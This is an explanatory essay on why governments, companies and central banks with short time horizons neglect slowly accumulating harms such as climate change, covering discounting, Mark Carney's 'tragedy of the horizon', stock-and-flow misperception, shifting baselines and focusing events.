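# Why institutions with short time horizons fail to act on slowly accumulating harms

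## Time horizons, discounting and harms that build up slowly

Elections, company accounts and performance reviews come round every few months or years, but some of the harms that governments, companies and regulators could prevent take decades to build up. Much of the damage arrives after the decision-makers have left their posts. Economists, political scientists, psychologists and philosophers have tried to explain why institutions so often fail to act on such harms, even after a clear warning. Climate change is the usual example. Mark Carney (2015), then Governor of the Bank of England, called it a "tragedy of the horizon" in *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon*. The Oxford political scientist Thomas Hale said in an interview about his book on the subject that pension systems, public infrastructure and population shifts raise the same difficulty (Maertens 2024, *Governing long problems*).

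### What sets a time horizon

A decision-maker's time horizon is the latest date at which a decision's consequences still affect how others judge or pay that person, or what the law requires of the post. It is separate from foresight, since a finance minister can believe a sixty-year population forecast and still have a horizon that ends at the next election.

Terms of office are the most familiar source of short time horizons. Members of the US House of Representatives serve two years, the president serves four, and a British House of Commons lasts five at most. In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, a philosophical paper on climate policy, Stephen Gardiner (2006) identified the next election cycle and the politician's own career as the time horizons that matter in democratic institutions.

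Listed companies work to a shorter cycle than a term of office. Those in the United States have had to report every quarter since 1970, while the EU requires half-yearly reports, according to *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026). In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed letting companies choose half-yearly reports. Some months later, Mondaq's *Optional Semi-Annual Reporting For All Canadian Public Companies* (2026) reported that the agency was still reviewing comments on the proposal. But a reporting period is a weaker limit than a term of office, because it affects how often managers are judged more than how far ahead investors look. A share price can reflect profits that investors expect many years later.

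Job tenure also limits time horizons. Chief executives who left listed companies in 2025 had served 7.1 years on average, according to Russell Reynolds Associates' *Global CEO Turnover Index*. The average fluctuates, and *When Stable CEO Turnover Masks a Deeper Risk* (Ekdahl, 2026) reported that the same index showed 9.0 years for the first half of 2026, up from 6.6. The time left in the job is what matters for a decision, since a chief executive considering a ten-year investment in her fifth year may well be gone before it pays off.

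An unelected body's mandate sets its time horizon. Carney put the horizon at two years for monetary policy and about a decade, the outer edge of a credit cycle, for financial stability. Both are short compared with a harm that lasts sixty years or more.

### Exponential discounting

Consequences beyond a horizon count for nothing. Discounting is more gradual: it marks a future loss down by some percentage for every year of delay, and the result is the value of that loss today. The yearly percentage is the discount rate. In the standard version, which economists call exponential, the rate stays the same every year and the markdown compounds. For a loss L that arrives in t years, at a yearly rate r,

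value today = L / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss of 100 in 30 years is divided by 1.03^30, or about 2.4, which makes it worth about 41 today. At 10%, the divisor is about 17 and the loss is worth about 6. If the loss is 60 years away, the two values fall to about 17 and 0.3. The present value is therefore about seven times higher at 3% than at 10% for a loss in 30 years, and about fifty times higher for a loss in 60. For a distant harm, the discount rate alone can determine whether prevention appears worthwhile.

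Discounting a future loss makes sense only if someone sets aside money to cover it and money can make good the damage. At 3% interest, $41 set aside today grows to about $100 in 30 years, so it would be foolish to spend $60 now to prevent a $100 loss then. But neither condition is safe to assume when the loss falls on people who are not yet born.

An institution can also apply a very high discount rate without anyone having chosen it. In *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006), the management scholar Max Bazerman describes a leading American university that renovated its infrastructure under a capital budget. To hold down the upfront cost, it passed over the products that were cheapest to run, giving up returns that its finance office would have been delighted to earn on the endowment. Bazerman notes that individuals also often prefer $20,000 today to $24,000 in a year, which implies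 a rate above 20% unless they badly need the money now. At 20%, a loss of 100 in 30 years is worth about 0.4 today.

At a discount rate of 3%, a plan to pay 50 in year 10 to avert a loss of 100 in year 30 looks worthwhile today. If the rate stays constant, the plan will still look worthwhile in year 10, because only the 20-year gap between payment and loss matters. In practice, planners often put off what they had planned to do because of present bias, the extra weight people give to the immediate period.

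### The four properties of a slow harm

A slow harm builds up, shows its effects after a delay, is hard to reverse, and mostly affects people in the future. The harm from carbon dioxide emissions has all four properties, which is one reason so much of the writing on the subject uses it as an example.

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere as a stock, and each year's emissions are a flow into it. Even if emissions fall, the stock keeps growing as long as more carbon dioxide enters the atmosphere than leaves it. Traffic noise, by contrast, stops when the traffic does. Each year's increase can also be small enough to ignore. Gardiner cited emissions growth of about 2% a year, which compounds to 22% in ten years and 35% in fifteen.

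When harm lags behind its cause, early evidence understates the problem. Suppose a factory releases one unit of a pollutant a year, and each unit does its damage twenty years later. By the time the first damage appears, the factory has already released twenty units, and closing it that day would still leave nearly two decades of damage to come. The climate behaves somewhat like this. Gardiner cites estimates that past emissions had by 2000 already committed the world to at least another 0.5°C of warming, and perhaps more than 1°C, on top of the 0.6°C scientists had observed by then. The lag also makes it hard to connect the effect with its cause, and he thinks this weakens the motivation to act.

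If a harm is easy to reverse, an institution can wait, see how bad it gets and then clean up. That approach does not work for carbon dioxide. The geophysicist David Archer, whom Gardiner quotes, expected 17–33% of the carbon from fossil fuels to remain in the atmosphere after a thousand years and 10–15% after ten thousand. Delay also makes a later switch away from fossil fuels more expensive, because companies keep building power stations and other equipment that run on them.

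People hurt by a problem are often the ones who push for a remedy, but most victims of slowly building harms live later, and those not yet born cannot do so. In his conversation with Maertens, Hale calls the stakes of these future people "shadow interests", which influence politics today only if someone alive chooses to speak for them.

All four properties come in degrees. Hale reserves his term "long problems" for cases where cause and effect span more than one human generation. A slow harm can develop faster than that, and some of the people who caused it may live to suffer from it. Climate change has all four properties strongly. It is much less settled whether they apply to gradual disempowerment, the thesis that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without a sudden AI takeover.

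### Three reasons for inaction

An institution may fail to act on a slow harm because it does not notice the harm, gives it little weight, or nobody in it benefits from acting. An outside observer sees the same inaction in all three cases.

Suppose a coastal city's sea wall will fail in 30 years and cause a loss of 100 million, while repairing it today would cost 20 million. The city might fail to act for three reasons. First, no engineer may have inspected the wall, in which case new information would help. Second, the engineers may have reported the fault, but the council's economists use a discount rate of 10%, value the loss at 6 million today and advise against the repair. At a rate of 3%, they would value the loss at 41 million and recommend the repair. Third, the mayor may shelve the repair even if the economists recommend it, because she would have to raise a tax this year, her term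 ends in four years, and preventing a flood 30 years away will win her no votes. Changing her decision would require different political rewards.

Bazerman has a similar scheme, in which leaders must recognise a threat, prioritise it and mobilise resources against it. The last step matches only loosely, since mobilisation can also fail for lack of money or legislative votes. But he gives rewards a large role, and remarks that leaders are unlikely to get credit for avoiding disasters the public never knew about.

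Bazerman applied the scheme to the attacks of 11 September 2001. He concluded that the Clinton administration had recognised the weakness of airline security, which a commission under Vice President Gore had set out, but gave it too low a priority, and that the Bush administration failed to recognise the problem. No single agency was responsible for prevention, either. On climate change, he thought that recognition was not the main obstacle, because scientists agreed so strongly. He attributed the inaction to shorter-term priorities and to lobbying by the car, oil and coal industries, and he saw the Bush administration's professed doubts about warming as a political excuse for giving it a low priority.

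These are one scholar's interpretations of single cases, and he judged the first knowing how it had ended. He did not compare them with warnings of harms that never happened, which leaders also have to sort through. Still, his interpretation of the Bush administration's doubts is useful because it suggests that an institution may recognize a harm it claims not to see. Even honest people can be unclear about whether they have noticed a harm. Bazerman told the Harvard Gazette (2014) that the truth often lies between not noticing and noticing without acting, because busy people who half expect bad news tend not to look further.

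A more accurate warning directly removes only the failure to notice. In the sea wall example, the council might have thought the chance of failure was one in two until a new survey showed it was certain. At a 10% discount rate, the expected loss rises from about 3 million to about 6 million in today's money, still far less than the 20 million repair. At 3%, it rises from just under 21 million to 41 million, so the repair was already just worth its cost before the survey. The survey doubles the expected loss, but it changes neither the recommendation at either rate nor the fact that the mayor's term ends in four years.

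A warning can do more indirectly, by rousing voters who then reward a mayor for building, or by persuading a legislature to rewrite a mandate. But a warning about a slow harm has to work before people feel the effects, when the threat is uncertain and few are thinking about it. Hale calls this the "early action paradox", and he told Maertens that opponents of action thrive in such conditions. Waiting would settle the doubts, but by then it would be too late to prevent much of the damage.

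### Horizon problems and commons problems

A horizon problem has a similar logic to a commons problem, in which someone's actions harm other people who are alive now, except that the harm falls on people who come later. The two problems differ considerably in how easy they are to solve.

The standard example of a commons problem is pollution by several countries at once, which Gardiner reduces to two claims. Every country would rather that all of them restrict their pollution than that none do. Yet each country, deciding for itself, does better by not restricting its own, whatever the others do. The usual solution is an agreement with sanctions that make free-riding unprofitable. Such an agreement is hard to arrange without a world government, but it is possible in principle, because the countries have a common interest in it and already deal with one another on trade and security.

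Generations face the same problem as countries. Almost every generation prefers that all generations restrain themselves, but each does better by not restraining itself when its turn comes to decide. The exception is the first generation, which would bear the burden of restraint without benefiting from anyone else's, so it has no selfish reason to join. Sanctions and reciprocity, which work on a commons, don't work here because later generations do not exist when the first one decides, and so can neither punish it nor offer it anything in return. Each later generation then faces the same choice, with more damage to live with.

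A single government for the whole world would have no commons problem, because no rival could free-ride, but it would still have a horizon problem, because it would answer to people alive today. A country that underfunds its own pension system also has a horizon problem and hardly any commons problem. Boats that overfish a bay where the fish recover in two years have mainly a commons problem.

Generations overlap, and many people care what happens to their grandchildren. The bleak version of the horizon problem makes the strong assumptions that generations do not overlap and that each cares only about what happens in its own time. Gardiner grants that overlap complicates the problem but doubts that it removes it. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, he describes passing burdens to successors as the default, one that may be decisive where other motives, such as moral conviction,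 are absent. He considers this only one of the main reasons for inaction on climate change, along with the power of fossil-fuel interests and the failure of existing institutions to represent even the people now alive.

A harm can be both a commons problem and a horizon problem. With climate change, countries free-ride on each other's emissions cuts, and together they leave later generations to bear the damage. An agreement may address the commons problem without addressing the horizon problem. Governments that represent only their present citizens could make an agreement that suits them all and keep to it, but in Gardiner's view it would probably cut emissions by much less than one that also counted the interests of their future citizens.

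## Mark Carney's "tragedy of the horizon"

Carney gave the speech on 29 September 2015, ten weeks before the Paris climate summit, at a dinner at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. He also chaired the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, and G20 finance ministers had asked the board how the financial sector could take account of climate change. Carney told his audience that recorded weather-related loss events had tripled since the 1980s and that insurers' average yearly losses from them had risen from about $10 billion to about $50 billion, adjusted for inflation. He then asked why nobody was doing more about climate change.

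### The argument

His answer comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The catastrophic effects of climate change will fall beyond the business cycle, the political cycle and the mandates of technical authorities such as central banks.
2. The present generation has no direct incentive to prevent a cost that later generations will bear.
3. Central banks' horizons are short, at two to three years for monetary policy (two in some copies of the speech) and about a decade for financial stability.
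4. Warming depends on cumulative emissions, so delay makes it more expensive to stay below any given temperature.
5. Therefore, by the time climate change becomes a defining issue for financial stability, it may already be too late.

Carney explained a year later in *Resolving the climate paradox* (2016), a lecture in Berlin, that by "too late" he meant only too late to stabilise the atmosphere at two degrees of warming. He said the same in *A New Horizon* (2019). Cutting emissions after that point would still limit the damage.

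The conclusion follows from the premises only if institutions wait until a harm comes within their horizon, and if the world has by then emitted most of what a two-degree limit allows. Carney offered fairly thin evidence that institutions wait. He cited surveys in which few business leaders named climate change as a pressing near-term risk, and noted that credit ratings typically look only three to five years ahead. The surveys show what executives worried about but not why, and some executives may have expected governments to deal with the problem.

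His case on emissions was stronger. Because carbon dioxide accumulates, a temperature limit implies a carbon budget, a total amount that the world can still emit. In his Berlin lecture, Carney cited a budget of 1,000 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide from 2011 onwards, which came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject. Suppose the world emits 40 gigatonnes a year and, once it starts cutting, lowers emissions by the same amount every year until they reach zero. If it starts at once, it has 50 years to finish and must cut 0.8 gigatonnes each year. If it waits ten years, it has 30 years and must cut 1.3. If it waits twenty, it has only 10 years and must cut 4. For a budget B, yearly emissions E and a delay of d years,

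required yearly cut = E² / (2 × (B − E × d))

Delay uses up the budget and shrinks the divisor towards zero, so the second ten years of waiting do far more harm than the first. The example leaves out the possibility that clean technology will become cheaper in the meantime, which would favour waiting.

### Physical, liability and transition risk

Carney described three channels through which climate change could hurt banks, insurers and investors. Physical risk is the damage that floods, storms and other weather do to property and trade. Researchers at Lloyd's had estimated that a 20 cm rise in sea level at the tip of Manhattan since the 1950s raised insured losses from Superstorm Sandy in New York by 30%. Liability risk arises when people who have suffered from climate change seek compensation from the companies they hold responsible, whose insurers may have to pay. Carney compared these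 claims to those over asbestos, which analysts expected to cost insurers $85 billion in the United States. He thought it was too early to take the comparison very far, because most climate lawsuits had so far failed.

Transition risk is the loss investors face when the move away from fossil fuels changes what their assets are worth. By Carney's figures, the carbon budget for limiting warming to two degrees came to between a fifth and a third of the world's proven reserves of oil, gas and coal. Companies could not burn the rest within that budget without expensive carbon-capture equipment. Fossil-fuel and mining companies, along with heavy energy users such as utilities and chemical firms, accounted for about a third of the world's shares and bonds.

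Some physical damage is already here, and liability claims could take decades to arrive, but a transition loss can come whenever investors' expectations change. A regulator who looks ten years ahead has little reason to think about a flood in 2080, but good reason to worry that oil shares might crash next year because investors have come to expect strict limits on carbon. Transition risk therefore let Carney raise climate change as a problem within his mandate, even though most of the harm lay beyond it.

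By 2016, Carney had an example of transition risk in US coal. The combined market value of the four largest US producers had fallen by more than 99% since the end of 2010, and three of them had filed for bankruptcy. But Carney plotted the collapse against natural gas prices and new rules on mercury and coal ash as well as climate policy, so the collapse is a poor measure of transition risk by itself.

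Insurers complicate his diagnosis because they can notice a harm and price it, yet protect themselves without preventing it. Carney thought they had some of the strongest short-term incentives to understand climate change and tackle it, and Lloyd's already required underwriters to consider it in their business plans. But insurers typically sell cover for a year at a time. Warren Buffett, whom Carney quotes in the Berlin lecture, did not regard climate change as a threat to his company's insurance business, since it could raise premiums every year as the risk grew. Insurers can also stop offering cover. In parts of the Caribbean, Carney said, householders could no longer buy private insurance, after which mortgage lending dried up, house values collapsed and people abandoned neighbourhoods.

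### The climate "Minsky moment"

Carney also warned that correcting the problem too abruptly could cause a Minsky moment (named after the American economist Hyman Minsky), a sudden collapse in asset prices after a long calm in which investors have taken on too much risk. In the climate version, a new policy, technology or disaster makes investors reassess many companies' prospects at once. They sell, prices fall, and the losses push other investors to sell. Banks and bondholders become more cautious, and credit stays expensive for a long time, even for companies unconnected to fossil fuels.

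Carney called this second problem "success is failure", because a rapid move to a low-carbon economy could damage the financial system. That damage could then slow the transition. In his speech *Climate change and monetary policy*, Philip Lane (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, noted that companies developing green technology depend unusually heavily on outside finance. He was discussing higher interest rates, but a credit squeeze after a crash would presumably hurt these companies too.

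The warning that favours haste and the one that favours caution are both reasons to start early. In the carbon budget example, waiting twenty years means cutting emissions five times as fast, which leaves investors much less time to adjust. The Bank of England tested the idea in 2021 with an exercise on how banks and insurers would cope with different climate scenarios. James Talbot, who chairs an international group of central banks working on climate change and monetary policy, said in a speech at the London School of Economics in February 2026 that an early, well-managed transition cost the financial system less in the exercise than late action or none. The results depend on the scenarios' assumptions, though, and the crash remains hypothetical. Talbot also reported that the Bank's analysis in December 2025 found that a sudden reassessment could cause a material adjustment in asset prices,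 with losses for investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system.

### What the remedy assumes

Carney wanted companies to disclose how much carbon they emitted and how they planned to reach net zero. He said nearly 400 disclosure schemes already existed but were too inconsistent for investors to compare companies, so he proposed an industry task force to write a common standard. The Financial Stability Board set up the task force within months. He also suggested that governments publish a minimum and maximum future carbon price, and that regulators test how companies would fare under severe climate scenarios.

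With better information, investors would mark down the companies most exposed to a transition. Those companies would find it harder to raise money and would have a reason to change their plans early. Prices would fall over years instead of all at once, and governments could watch the market's reaction and adjust their policies. Carney thought this would make climate policy a little more like monetary policy.

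Whether markets adjust early depends on what investors expect governments to do. Suppose a power company is worth 100 if nobody restricts its emissions and 40 if the government enforces a limit ten years from now. Investors who think the limit is 90% likely will value the company at 46 today, while those who think it is 20% likely will value it at 88. Perfect disclosure of the company's emissions does not change either probability. If investors expect the next government to drop the limit, they will conclude from accurate information that the shares are fairly safe to hold. Carney accepted this, saying that a market could bring the adjustment forward only if investors had the information and found both government policy and private technology credible.

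Information alone could not make investors act on climate damage, and one of Carney's own figures shows why. He said in Berlin that markets bring the future forward, and that at the low interest rates of 2016 about 90% of the value of a typical German utility bond came from payments more than five years away. Bondholders therefore care about distant payments that they will receive, which suggests that distance alone does not explain why investors neglect climate damage. They have no financial reason to care about the damage a utility's emissions do to other people, however soon it comes, unless a government makes the utility pay for it.

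So the remedy needs governments that can make long-term promises and keep them, but Carney had listed the political cycle among the horizons that were too short. He put some hope in the Paris Agreement, under which countries regularly update their pledges and are supposed to make each one more ambitious than the last. When he spoke in 2016, the pledges implied warming of at least 2.7 degrees by 2100 even if every country kept them. Lane, citing UN estimates, put the figure at 2.3 to 2.5 degrees for current pledges and about 2.8 for the policies now in force. The pledges have improved, but investors still have reason to doubt them because current policies fall short of them.

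Carney ruled out a more forceful role for central banks. He said that financial policymakers would not drive the transition, because elected governments had to choose the policy. Capital rules set how much loss-absorbing funding banks and insurers must have, and regulators could try to speed up green investment by requiring less of it for low-carbon loans. Carney called this approach flawed. The rules exist to keep the financial system safe, and he said that using them for other ends had proved dangerous in the past, though he gave no example. His position respects the limits of a central bank's mandate, but it leaves the main decisions to politicians, who face the next election.

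### Horizon, commons or substitutes

Climate change is a tragedy of the commons as well as a tragedy of the horizon. Carney contrasted the two, and said the solution to the tragedy of the commons lay in property rights and control of supply. Suppose a country would suffer 2% of the world's climate damage and could spend $10 billion to prevent $100 billion of damage worldwide. Its own citizens would gain only $2 billion, so even a government that planned for the year 2100 and did not discount the future would have little reason to spend the money alone. Carney left the overall limit on emissions to the governments meeting in Paris, but his diagnosis does not explain why they find it so hard to agree.

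Canadian Conservative politician Michelle Rempel Garner thinks Carney, who became Canada's Liberal prime minister in 2025, missed a different obstacle. She wrote *The real "Tragedy of the Horizon" was believing Mark Carney* (2026) during the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, amid news reports that Europe had only a few weeks of jet fuel left. She argued that the world lacked cheap, widely available substitutes for oil and gas, and that Carney had assumed they would appear. In her view, this lack of substitutes left Western countries vulnerable when authoritarian states cut off supplies, and Canada should have built far more capacity to export liquefied natural gas.

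Part of this criticism is fair. A government that cared about the year 2100 as much as about next year would still move slowly if clean energy cost several times as much as fossil fuel. Carney's four premises don't cover the price of the alternatives, and Lane cites estimates that the EU needs extra investment of 2.7% to 3.7% of GDP a year until 2030 to replace carbon-intensive technology. But Carney made credible private technology a condition of his remedy, so he did not take substitutes for granted. He can be faulted for not asking how likely that technology was. Rempel Garner also claims that the speech helped bring about the energy crisis, but offers little evidence beyond the order of events and Carney's influence on policy.

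The evidence from the energy shock is mixed. According to Lane, wind, solar and batteries have become much cheaper, and wholesale electricity prices reacted less to the jump in gas prices in countries with more renewable or nuclear power. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, named Spain and Portugal as examples in *Climate, nature and monetary policy* (2026), a speech at the same conference. These alternatives to gas seem to have protected electricity consumers from the kind of shock that worries Rempel Garner, but they do little to relieve a shortage of jet fuel. Extra gas from Canada could have eased the gas shortage, but burning it would have used up some of the carbon budget. It would have lowered emissions only where it replaced a dirtier fuel, such as coal.

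Short horizons also count against clean energy. A wind farm costs a lot to build and little to run, while a gas plant needs fuel for as long as it operates. An investor or minister who looks only a few years ahead will see most of the wind farm's costs and few of its savings. A lack of affordable substitutes for fossil fuels in any given year may partly reflect earlier decisions by people with short horizons.

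Lagarde said that the green transition had lost pace even as awareness grew, that emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2025, and that some governments were backtracking. The horizon diagnosis alone would not predict this. If distance were the only obstacle, governments should have acted faster as the damage came closer. Lagarde blamed the slowdown partly on climate change becoming a partisan issue, and mentioned disputes in Europe over whether the transition had raised energy bills. Carney could reply that the worst damage is still decades away, but voters who dislike a policy's cost, or the party proposing it, may resist it however soon the benefits would come.

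### Climate effects inside the policy horizon

Central bankers now say climate change already affects their work. In a speech at Oxford in May 2025, Talbot said it was becoming relevant to the economy within the horizon of monetary policy. Two months later, in *Weathering the storm*, Sarah Breeden (2025), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave examples of risks to prices and financial stability that were then emerging. Talbot still put the horizon at two to three years in 2026, but some of the damage now falls within it. He cited European Central Bank research which found that the extreme heat of summer 2022 added 0.7 percentage points to food price inflation in Europe and 0.3 points to inflation overall. Lane estimated the effect of the 2025 heatwave on unprocessed food prices in the euro area at 0.4 to 0.7 points.

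These figures support part of Carney's point about lateness. Lane put current warming at about 1.4 degrees, so the world had come roughly 70% of the way to two degrees before central banks began to see modest effects in their inflation figures. The food price figures do not refute Carney, who was talking about catastrophic effects, far more serious than a rise of less than one percentage point. There is not yet enough evidence to judge his larger claim about financial stability. Talbot said the risks were getting closer, with significant uncertainty about when and where they would hit, and neither he nor Lane called climate change the defining issue. Carney's claim is also hard to disprove because he said only that it "may" be too late once climate change became the defining issue.

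An institution can fail to prevent a harm even when the harm falls within its time horizon. Lane cited a study that found world GDP per person would be more than 20% higher today if there had been no warming between 1960 and 2019, though he warned that estimates vary widely. That loss is about 0.3% a year over six decades, which is easy to miss among ordinary economic fluctuations. Monetary policy deals mainly with those fluctuations. A central bank can respond to a jump in food prices, or ignore it if it looks temporary, but interest rates are a poor tool for stopping the heat that caused it.

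The Bank of England began working on climate change around 2014, before the damage had reached its horizon. It started with insurers, and in 2019 it told banks and insurers to treat climate change as a financial risk. Work on monetary policy came later. Talbot called it the least developed part of the Bank's climate work, and said it was getting more attention now that the effects had begun to show over the shorter run. The Bank's early start suggests that a short mandate need not stop an institution from studying a distant harm, though the mandate did limit what the Bank could do about it. Talbot said in 2026, much as Carney had in 2015, that the path of climate policy was a matter for elected officials.

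## Why slow harms go unnoticed until late

Institutions often have figures on a slow harm years before they act on it. But people tend to misread such figures, and living through the change does little to correct their misreading.

### How accumulation misleads

Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of a pollutant. Factories add 10 tonnes a year and natural processes remove 5, so the stock grows by 5 tonnes a year. The government then makes the factories cut their discharge to 7 tonnes. The inflow has fallen by 30%, but the lake still gains 2 tonnes a year, because

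stock next year = stock this year + inflow − outflow

Pollution in the lake stops building up only when the inflow falls to 5 tonnes a year, half its original level. If fish start to die once the lake holds 130 tonnes, cutting discharges by almost a third delays the first deaths from year 6 to year 15. Until then, an environment minister can truthfully announce that discharges are down, even though the lake is more polluted than ever.

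Keeping the outflow fixed is a simplification. If the lake instead clears 5% of what it holds each year, the stock levels off at 140 tonnes after the cut. It passes 130 tonnes after about 27 years, so the fish still die.

Even highly educated adults get this wrong. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) tested graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students saw a curve of atmospheric carbon dioxide rising and then levelling off, and had to sketch emissions that would produce it. Emissions at the time were about twice removals, the same ratio as in the lake, and in any correct answer the two end up equal. Most students thought the amount of carbon dioxide could stabilise while emissions stayed above removals, which is like expecting a bathtub to stop filling while the tap runs faster than the drain. Many drew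 emissions that followed the shape of the carbon dioxide curve.

Someone who makes this mistake will underestimate the harm done by waiting. If the lake reaches 130 tonnes and the fish start dying, a steady discharge of 10 tonnes a year will still add 5 tonnes a year to the lake, so stopping discharges from growing is not enough, even if it seems to be. Sterman and Booth Sweeney linked this mistake to a contradiction in American surveys, in which most people called climate change a serious risk but thought large emissions cuts could wait. They suggested that misunderstanding might explain the weak support for such cuts better than high discount rates do.

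If they are right, better teaching could change policy, but their experiment can't establish that because it tested how students read a graph, not what they would pay for.

### Shifting baselines

People judge whether something is unusual by comparing it with what they consider normal. If their idea of normal moves along with a slow change, they may never notice much difference. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995, when he described how each generation of researchers took the fish stocks of its own early career as the natural state.

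For weather, the baseline moves much faster than that. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated its speed from 2.18 billion Twitter posts written by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They identified posts about the weather by keyword and checked the method by hand on 6,000 posts. For each county and week of the year, they compared the number of weather posts with how far the temperature departed from its 1981–1990 average. Some places and seasons had warmed or cooled more than others since the 1980s, so the researchers could compare people used to an unusual temperature with people new to it. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

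At first, people commented more when cold weather was unusually cold. But in counties where such cold had returned for more than five years in a row, they no longer found it worth mentioning. This pattern implies that people judge what weather is normal by what they experienced two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most. Unusual heat seemed to lose its novelty even faster, but that result is less certain because it comes from a smaller sample of hot and humid weeks, and the estimates became much less precise when the researchers included drier places.

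People might stop talking about unusual temperatures because they have adapted to them, perhaps by buying air conditioners. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative even after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures.

People who compare the present with only a few years ago miss nearly all of a steady long-term trend. Suppose a town warms by 0.05°C a year. After 60 years it is 3°C warmer than at the start, but a resident who compares today with five years ago notices a difference of only 0.25°C, the same as in year 10. One cool year can easily hide that difference. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimate of the baseline people use to 40 climate simulations with high emissions, about a quarter of the years in this century were cooler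 than people would have expected.

Twitter users are not a cross-section of the public, and people can stop mentioning something they still know about. The researchers did find that belief in climate change varied between counties with recent temperature anomalies, even after they accounted for longer-run warming, but they considered this result preliminary. Their study also covers only average temperatures, and people may find it harder to get used to floods, storms and wildfires.

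An institution can partly protect itself by recording a baseline and keeping it fixed. Scientists use several baselines, from the preindustrial period to the most recent 30 years. A regularly updated 30-year average also moves with the trend, though much more slowly than a resident's memory.

### Yes-or-no records

How a record presents a slow change also affects how large the change seems. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 under a slightly different title, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Some participants saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while others saw only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends.

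People who saw the freeze record rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. They also thought the temperature had changed more, though they had seen no temperatures. Adding a trend line to the temperature graph did not remove the gap. The result also held for five real lakes, with ratings of 7.8 and 6.7, but the researchers had chosen lakes with especially strong trends in freezing.

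A second experiment suggests a reason. Of the people who saw a freeze record, 73% reported a sudden change in the pattern, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Neither kind of graph contained one, because the underlying change was gradual. People who thought they saw a sudden change also rated the impact of climate change higher.

Liu and colleagues then checked whether a statistical model would also find sudden shifts in these records. By Bayes' rule, for each year i,

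P(shift in year i | data) ∝ P(data | shift in year i) × P(shift in year i)

The researchers treated every year as equally likely in advance, so each year's probability depended on how well the record fitted one fixed pattern before that year and another after it. The probability tended to concentrate on a few years with yes-or-no data but was more spread out with temperatures, because the model could treat a gradual rise as ordinary variation between winters. When they made the model assume much less variation than there really was, it produced sharper peaks for temperatures too. The illusion may therefore come partly from the data and not just from human psychology. But the test is incomplete, because the model allows only for a sudden shift and can't identify a gradual change.

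People probably care more about skating than about a temperature reading, which could also explain the gap. In a further experiment with 200 people, the researchers replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with "below 29°F" and "above 29°F". The emotional wording made some difference when the trend was faint but little when the trend was clear.

The participants spent about two minutes on the task, and nobody measured whether they behaved differently afterwards. They also saw 80 winters of data in one sitting, whereas people usually experience winters a year apart. Liu and colleagues leave open whether someone would get used to a lake that no longer freezes, as Twitter users did to unusual temperatures.

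The fairness of such graphs is also open to question. Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist, a climate news site, that "we are not hoodwinking people", and both graphs represent the same warming. But the freeze record left more people with a false belief about how the change had happened. An agency that publishes a freeze record could print the temperatures beside it and say that the change was gradual.

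Yes-or-no records also tend to give late warning. A lake whose winters warm from −15°C to −8°C may freeze every year, so its freeze record will show no change until it is close to the threshold, while its temperature record will show the warming earlier. Liu and colleagues recommend defining a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions, which an institution could do before the harm gets near it. For the polluted lake, the most useful graph would probably show the total stock, a line at 130 tonnes, and the year in which the stock will cross that line at the present rate. A graph of falling discharges would be accurate but would mislead most readers.

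### Focusing events

Even a harm that officials measure and understand has to compete for their attention. A legislature can debate only so many problems in a session, and newspapers have limited space, so a new problem usually has to replace another one to get onto the agenda. A harm that grows by 2% this year gives nobody a particular reason to replace another problem with it now, so it can grow for a long time without moving up the agenda.

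In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. He thought that statistics were often not enough and that problems needed "a little push". In his account, problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely independently. A focusing event can bring them together for a while, and people who already have a solution use the opportunity to promote it. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain sudden changes in the political agenda somewhat differently. In their account, established institutions keep attention on the existing agenda, while outsiders try to redefine a problem or take it to other decision-makers. Pressure can build for years with little visible result before the agenda changes.

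Thomas Birkland tightened Kingdon's loose definition of a focusing event so that researchers could measure such events. In *After Disaster*, he defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, affects a definable area or group, and comes to the attention of policymakers and the public at almost the same time. The event is only "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will attract.

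The standard example of a focusing event leading to action is the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, which led Congress to pass the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after years of deadlock over oil pollution. Such cases are easy to remember, which makes focusing events look more powerful than they are. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. But *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, notes that many disasters fail to produce the mobilisation that usually goes with a change of agenda. School shootings in the United States receive enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy, partly because opposing sides flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. Even when a legislature passes a law, the law may just give more money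 to existing programmes.

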